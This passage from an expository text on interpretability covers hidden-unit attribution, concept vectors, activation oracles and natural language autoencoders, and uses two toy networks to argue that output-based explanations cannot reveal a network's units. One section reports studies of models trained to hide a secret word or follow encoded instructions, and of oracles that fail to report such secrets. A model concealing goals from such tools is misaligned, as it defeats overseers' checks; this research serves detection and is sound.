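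A unit may also respond to several concepts. Freiesleben illustrates this with activation maximisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues applied it three times to the same unit with slightly different settings, and the images seemed to show cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Dissection would keep only the best-matching label for such a unit. Ablation would not separate the concepts either, because setting the unit to zero removes its response to all of them.

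The generated images are not conclusive evidence about a unit. Freiesleben notes that they vary with the starting image and the objective, and that people tend to see familiar concepts in them. Dissection avoids this reliance on human impressions, but it ignores the 99% of positions where the unit is less active, and those activations can also affect the class score.

A network may also lack units that are easy to label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that dissection depends on such units emerging in training. Freiesleben cites experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos added a training penalty to control how strongly units specialised in particular classes. Discouraging specialisation sometimes improved accuracy, and encouraging it reduced accuracy. A classifier can therefore work well with units that dissection would describe poorly.

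Sparse autoencoders, one response to mixed units, rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many new features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Researchers need to test these features by ablation, just as they do units. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the small language model GPT-2 and found features that were strongly active for particular names. The model's task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name.

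The model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly after all 15 name features were removed. The more selective features also tended to affect the answer less (correlation −0.56). This was one task in one small model, but it shows that inferring a feature's importance from how closely it matches a concept can be misleading.

### Attributing a score to hidden units

Saliency methods can also show how much each unit, rather than each pixel, contributed to the score for one photograph. This takes much less computation than ablating every unit.

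Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed a method called conductance in 2018. It extends integrated gradients to hidden units. Along the same path from the baseline to the photograph, the conductance of unit h is

Cond<sub>h</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂y<sub>c</sub>/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

The formula for a unit's conductance multiplies how fast the class score changes with the unit by how fast the unit changes along the path. If all information passes through one layer, the conductances of its units add up to the change in the score. One can also divide each unit's conductance among the pixels that changed the unit.

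For network A at (1, 0.5), with a black baseline, this gives:

| | From the first patch | From the second patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Through h2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the integrated gradients result, which gave the first patch no credit. The rows above it show that this patch raises the score by 1 through h1 and lowers it by 1 through h2, so the two effects cancel. A reader cannot tell from a map of the pixels whether a patch's effects cancel or the network ignores the patch.

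Olah and colleagues (2018) used a simpler calculation in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They multiplied each activation in a layer by the gradient of the class score and added up the products for each channel, their term for a unit. They showed each total with an image generated to activate the channel, so a user could see what the channel seemed to respond to and how much it supported the class. This channel attribution is closely related to Grad-CAM, but it sums over positions for each unit instead of over units at each position. In network A the two hidden units again get 1 and −0.5. In a deeper network the results can differ from those of conductance, because a single gradient can miss the contribution of a saturated unit.

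Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation. The user starts from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer keeps the relevance of one or a few units and sets the rest to zero. Propagating what remains down to the pixels produces a map for those units alone. For a ski resort, the units labelled "snow" and "tree" could each have their own map, whereas an ordinary map would combine them. With the basic rule, the maps for h1 and h2 are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), the same as in the table.

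Freiesleben cites concept relevance propagation as an example of a method that assumes units represent human concepts, and warns that a faulty assumption will lead to faulty explanations. The warning applies to the names a user gives the maps. The maps don't depend on those names, though like all maps of this family they depend on the propagation rule.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

TCAV is better suited to concepts that are spread over many units because it looks for a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single unit. A user who wants to know whether "zebra" depends on stripes would:

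1. Collect images with stripes and images without, run both sets through the network, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
3. Take the vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with stripes.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activations a move in that direction, ∇<sub>a</sub>y<sub>c</sub> · v.

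The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. FaithTrace later used the same kind of derivative to choose texts for birds. According to Freiesleben, TCAV showed that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women.

The user supplies the concept through examples, so the vector may stand for something else that the examples share. Freiesleben imagines a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector for "basketball" might then stand for "orange" instead.

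### Asking a second network about activations

Hendricks and colleagues built a network that described birds in sentences, and Qi and colleagues built one that compressed a layer into a few numbers. Researchers have since combined the two approaches in explanation networks that turn a language model's activations into sentences. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has a list of activations for every token, called an activation vector, and these explanation networks describe a whole vector at once.

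Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about such vectors. The oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracles' training set contained about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the place where the vectors came from.

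One test used models that other researchers had trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations for a person's name. It correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favourite food?" for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

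These scores show that the oracles extract some information that is absent from the text, but most of their answers in several of the tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle can also fail to report something present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models with a secret word, expecting each oracle to become especially good at finding its own model's word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A simple linear classifier could still find the word in the oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle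 but was missing from its answer. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

This is an example of Bau's warning that an explanation network has its own limits and biases. A user who got no useful answer from such an oracle could wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement by training two networks together. A *verbaliser* V turns an activation vector a into a description z, and a *reconstructor* R tries to recover the vector from the description alone. They minimise

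L = E[|a − R(z)|²], with z drawn from V(a)

Success is measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector. The researchers first trained both networks on summaries in which another language model guessed what the model under study might be processing. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

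The researchers edited a description to test whether it mattered to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the references from rabbits to mice, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Like ablation, this method intervenes in the network's computation, but it tests a direction that may involve all the units of a layer.

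The two networks could have developed a private code, as L2X's networks did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructions depended mostly on the meaning of the words.

The descriptions often make false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the text the model had been reading and found many claims that the text contradicted or did not support. The rate of such claims stayed about the same throughout training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about people or other named things, and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for themes and to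 trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction is no guarantee of true descriptions. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained two autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones:

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Claims judged true of the text |
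|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false descriptions nearly always quoted the last token correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. False claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. Rewording a description would not expose this, because a paraphrase of a false claim carries the same information. At the start, 21% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were true, so training for better reconstruction made it less truthful. The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents, so its low figures should not be applied to Opus 4.6.

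Other evidence suggests that the descriptions do follow the content of the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activation vectors of single words, as in "king − man + woman". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", when the vectors came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The method also revealed the secret word in most cases when applied to the difference between a model and a retrained version of it, but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful retraining.

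Neither kind of system identifies which units a description comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a user cannot tell which part of a vector led to a claim, and that the verbaliser may infer things that the vector does not contain. Dissection's labels are much cruder, but each belongs to a particular unit that a researcher can switch off.

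## Whether the three methods explain the units

Saliency maps, surrogate models and explanation networks probably can't describe a classifier's units the way network dissection's labels do, because all three explain the classifier's outputs. Two classifiers can give the same outputs for every image and still have different units. An explanation of the outputs would be the same for both, so it couldn't describe the units of either.

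Bau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that saliency maps answer a different question, and that surrogates and explanation networks require an auxiliary model. Neither point implies the stronger claim that these methods reveal nothing about units. They come closest to that claim in their discussion, where they note that accuracy doesn't show how a network solves its task, since networks that differ in their sensitivity to shapes and textures can perform equally well. But accuracy is a single number, while a saliency map or a surrogate draws on much more of a network's behaviour, so the stronger claim needs its own proof.

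### Two networks with the same score and different units

The proof takes one more small network. Network B receives the same two patches as network A. (It has nothing to do with the one-pixel network B that illustrated the impossibility theorem.)

g1 = ReLU(x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

f = g1 − g2

Network A starts with the brightness of the first patch and subtracts any excess over the second. Network B starts with the second patch and subtracts any excess over the first. Both end up with the smaller of the two brightnesses. This follows from the fact that ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) for any number z. Since brightness is never negative,

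h1 − h2 = x1 − (x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) = g1 − g2

The table compares the two networks for the image (1, 0.5), with black as the baseline or replacement where a method needs one:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
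| LIME, default weights | about (0.5, 0.5) | about (0.5, 0.5) |
| Activations of the two hidden units | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Score with the first unit at zero | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score with the second unit at zero | 1 | 0.5 |

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME use only the scores of altered images, so they give two networks the same explanation when those scores match, provided LIME uses the same random copies for both. The gradient is calculated through the hidden units, but the result doesn't depend on which units compute the function. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the chain rule, by which a derivative calculated through a hidden layer equals the derivative of the whole function. The first patch has a gradient of 0 in network A because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel, and in network B because g1 doesn't depend on it and g2 is inactive.

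The units behave differently in the last three rows but the maps are the same, so nobody could work out the units' roles from the maps. The same is true of the two-question decision tree, and of an explanation network such as FastSHAP that learns only from outputs, if the developer uses the same training images and random choices for both networks.

The agreement has two small exceptions. First, the networks compute the same function only for brightnesses of zero or more, and SmoothGrad's noise can push a brightness below zero. With σ = 0.2, the second patch is negative in about 0.6% of the noisy copies, where the two gradients differ. Second, when the two patches are equally bright, the score has a bend and therefore no derivative. The usual rule for backpropagation through a ReLU then gives (1, 0) for network A and (0, 1) for network B. The path from black to (1, 1) runs entirely along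 this bend, so software for integrated gradients would also give different maps for that image.

The outputs place some limits on what the units can be. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the score can bend only where a unit switches on or off. Any such network that computes the smaller of the two patches' brightnesses therefore needs a unit that switches where the patches are equally bright, as h2 and g2 do. Someone who submitted enough images could find the bend, but couldn't tell on which side of it the unit is active.

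### Methods that use the units and then discard them

The argument also assumes that the three methods explain only outputs, which isn't true of some of them. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal to the second unit and follows only the first unit, so its map is (1, 0) for network A and (0, 1) for network B. With the positive-weights rule, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the whole score of 0.5 to the first unit, which gives (0.5, 0) for A and (0, 0.5) for B. LRP's basic rule gives (0, 0.5) for both networks, because here it equals gradient times input.

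These maps depend on the units but contain only values for pixels. If a developer deleted h2, network A would output x1 and its guided map would still be (1, 0), so a user can't tell from the map whether h2 exists.

A map can also be wrong about which pixels affect the score because it depends on the units. Suppose we add a third patch, x3, to network A's input, and two more units that both equal ReLU(x3), with weights of 9 and −9 in the score. Their contributions cancel, so the third patch never affects the score. But if that patch is white, the positive-weights rule ignores the −9 and assigns the third patch 0.45 of the 0.5, leaving only 0.05 for the first patch.

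*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a general construction of this kind for image classifiers. The construction uses a grid of images and classifiers in which each class score depends on only one cell. Adding a layer whose contributions cancel leaves every output unchanged, but LRP with the positive-weights rule then assigns nearly all the relevance to cells that do not affect the score.

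Grad-CAM uses a hidden layer directly, multiplying each unit's activations by its average gradient and adding up the results. For the hidden units here, the products are 1 and −0.5 in network A and 0.5 and 0 in network B. Both sums are 0.5, so the networks can be told apart by the separate products but not by the sum. A developer who wants to know about the units can keep the products separate, as channel attribution does.

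Some surrogates discard the units at a similar point. DeepRED merges its rules for neurons until they refer only to the network's inputs, and Koul and colleagues merged equivalent states of their finite-state machines. Stopping before this merging would give a longer description that is closer to the network's own computation, although a hidden state still combines many units.

TCAV keeps more information about the hidden layer. Suppose a user defines the concept "first patch lit" with one example, (1, 0.5), and one counterexample, (0, 0.5). The concept's direction runs from the counterexample's activations to the example's, and is (1, 0.5) in network A and (0, −0.5) in network B. Lighting the first patch therefore raises both units in network A but only lowers g2 in network B. The class score rises along the concept's direction in both networks, so their TCAV scores agree, but a researcher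 can still inspect the directions and see that they differ.

### What the bird sentences were meant to explain

Explanation networks don't have to leave out the units either. Hendricks and colleagues fed activations from the bird classifier into their sentence network, but trained it to write justifications.

Hendricks and colleagues left the units out deliberately, contrasting their aim with that of older systems that explained the mechanism behind a decision. It would be unfair to call the omission a failure of the method, but a user would be mistaken to read the generated sentence as an account of the classifier's reasoning.

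The paper ends by predicting that later models will look "deeper" into networks and perhaps begin to explain their internal mechanisms. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders have since done some of this for language models, although they describe a whole activation vector at once. The example of networks A and B does not count against these methods, because the two networks have different activations. The objection about auxiliary models still applies, because the network that describes the activations can describe them incorrectly.

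### Implementation invariance as a virtue

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) argues that attributions should ideally depend on what a network computes and not on how it is built, so two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. It criticises guided backpropagation, LRP and the deconvnet for lacking this property. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, made the property an axiom the following year and called it implementation invariance. They reasoned that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, and that this definition does not refer to the network's internal structure.

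They also had a practical reason. If an architecture can represent the same function with two different sets of weights, training may arrive at either, depending on the starting weights. Networks A and B are an example, since both have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. If a map of the pixels changed with the starting weights when the function didn't, a user would have good reason to distrust it.

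*Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks* (2020) defends the axiom on similar grounds, arguing that without it an attribution may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. The paper objects to an earlier method that looks for feature interactions in the first layer, because two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers. The axiom remains in use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to inputs that influence one another and proves that its method satisfies the axiom as long as the user assumes the same causal relations for both of the models being compared.

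The axiom and the argument about units therefore concern the same property, but one side considers unimportant the internal details that the other wants to know. Some details are unimportant to both. For example, if someone doubles the weights and bias leading into a ReLU unit and halves the weights leading out, the unit's activations double but the network's outputs stay the same. Dissection would still give the unit the same label, because it sets the threshold at the top 1% of the unit's own activations, and removing the unit would have the same effect as before. Turning network A into network B is a larger change, because it alters what the units respond to and the effect of removing them.

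Researchers who study units face a similar question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend checking which parts of an explanation hold across different implementations, such as networks trained from different random starting weights. They cite evidence that the algorithm a group of components carries out can stay fairly consistent while the individual components change. Networks A and B, for example, both have a unit that compares the two patches, but only network A has a unit that measures how much brighter the first patch is.

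### When a user needs to know about the units

Explaining a network's outputs is enough for many purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether a tag on an X-ray changes the diagnosis can vary the tag and record the diagnoses. Knowing what the units do would not change the result. Likewise, any question about how the score depends on the patches has the same answer for networks A and B.

The units matter when someone plans to alter the network. Suppose a developer wants to delete a hidden unit to save computation, and the first patch is brighter in all the test images. In network B, g2 is zero for all these images, so the developer can delete it without changing any test score. In network A, h2 is active for all of them, and deleting it would make the network output the brightness of the wrong patch. The output maps for the two networks are identical, so the developer can't use them to tell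 which unit is safe to delete. Deleting g2 is only safe for images like those in the test, because network B's output depends on g2 whenever the second patch is brighter.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, warns that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute their answers very differently, one from robust features and the other from a brittle shortcut. This case differs from that of networks A and B. If the shortcut fails on an image that the other model gets right, the two outputs differ for that image, so they can only have been identical on the images tested. An explanation of outputs could expose the shortcut if the user tried a suitable image.

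In practice, that image is hard to find, as with the hospital tag that nobody suspected. Barez and colleagues consider internal analysis most necessary when a guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs, or when verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But they point out that internal analysis takes more computation and researcher time, is often incomplete, and does not by itself give reliable control over the model's behaviour.

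Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

### What a unit's label leaves out

Networks A and B show that a network's outputs don't determine its hidden units, but the labels dissection gives those units don't determine the outputs either. If network A added its hidden units instead of subtracting one from the other, so that f = h1 + h2, the units would respond to the same images as before and dissection would give them the same labels. Yet the score at (1, 0.5) would be 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the network would no longer compute the smaller brightness.

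Ablation distinguishes these two networks. Setting h2 to zero raises the original network's score by 0.5 and lowers the altered network's score by 0.5. But Hu and colleagues argue that ablation shows only that changing a component affects the behaviour (its *causal relevance*), not what operation the component performs (its *causal role*). They credit Bau and colleagues with finding interpretable units that affected behaviour when manipulated, and warn against treating every interpretable unit as a mechanism.

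In Network A, removing h2 at (1, 0.5) raises the score by 0.5. This fits two descriptions of h2. It could measure how much brighter the first patch is than the second (1 − 0.5), or how far the second patch is from white (also 1 − 0.5). At (0.5, 0.2), removing h2 should raise the score by 0.3 under the first description and by 0.8 under the second. The score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the first description is correct. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which researchers state what operation they think a component performs and check predictions that follow from it.

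In a large network, the other components may also respond to the ablation. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly compensated for the removal of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They compare this to experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, but permanently damaging it caused only passing deficits. The size of an ablation's effect therefore depends on both what the removed component did and how the other components react.

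### Where recent surveys draw the line

Recent surveys mostly agree with the argument's conclusion, but they differ over which methods it applies to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that saliency maps, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME and SHAP explain decisions by input-output sensitivity or feature importance, not by the internal mechanisms that compute the answer. This description is too broad for guided backpropagation, whose map differs between networks A and B even though they give the same output for every input, but the map still doesn't describe a mechanism.

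Barez and colleagues use more careful criteria, requiring a mechanistic analysis to examine something inside the model and to support causal claims through interventions such as ablation. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps do not qualify because they identify the inputs that matter without showing the computations that connect those inputs to the output. The labels from the 2017 version of dissection meet only the first requirement, while the ablations added in 2020 meet both.

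According to the same survey, an exception is that attribution methods begin to overlap with mechanistic ones when researchers apply them to hidden layers. Conductance, the extension of integrated gradients to hidden units, assigns scores of 1 and −0.5 to network A's units and 0.5 and 0 to network B's, so it distinguishes two networks that integrated gradients can't. Concept vectors such as TCAV's are a similar case, according to the survey, because they describe correlations until a researcher moves the activations along the concept's direction and observes what happens.

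Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The explanation "Take the first patch and subtract its excess over the second" gives the right score for both small networks, but its steps match only network A's units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to follow the entire causal chain. Dissection doesn't meet this requirement, because it identifies units that matter to "ski resort" without showing how earlier layers produce their activations or how later layers combine them.

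Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based methods from mechanistic interpretability altogether, whereas Barez and colleagues accept them when a researcher also intervenes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't intend "mechanistic" as praise, however, and expect that methods outside their definition could be useful in practice or as a starting point for mechanistic work.
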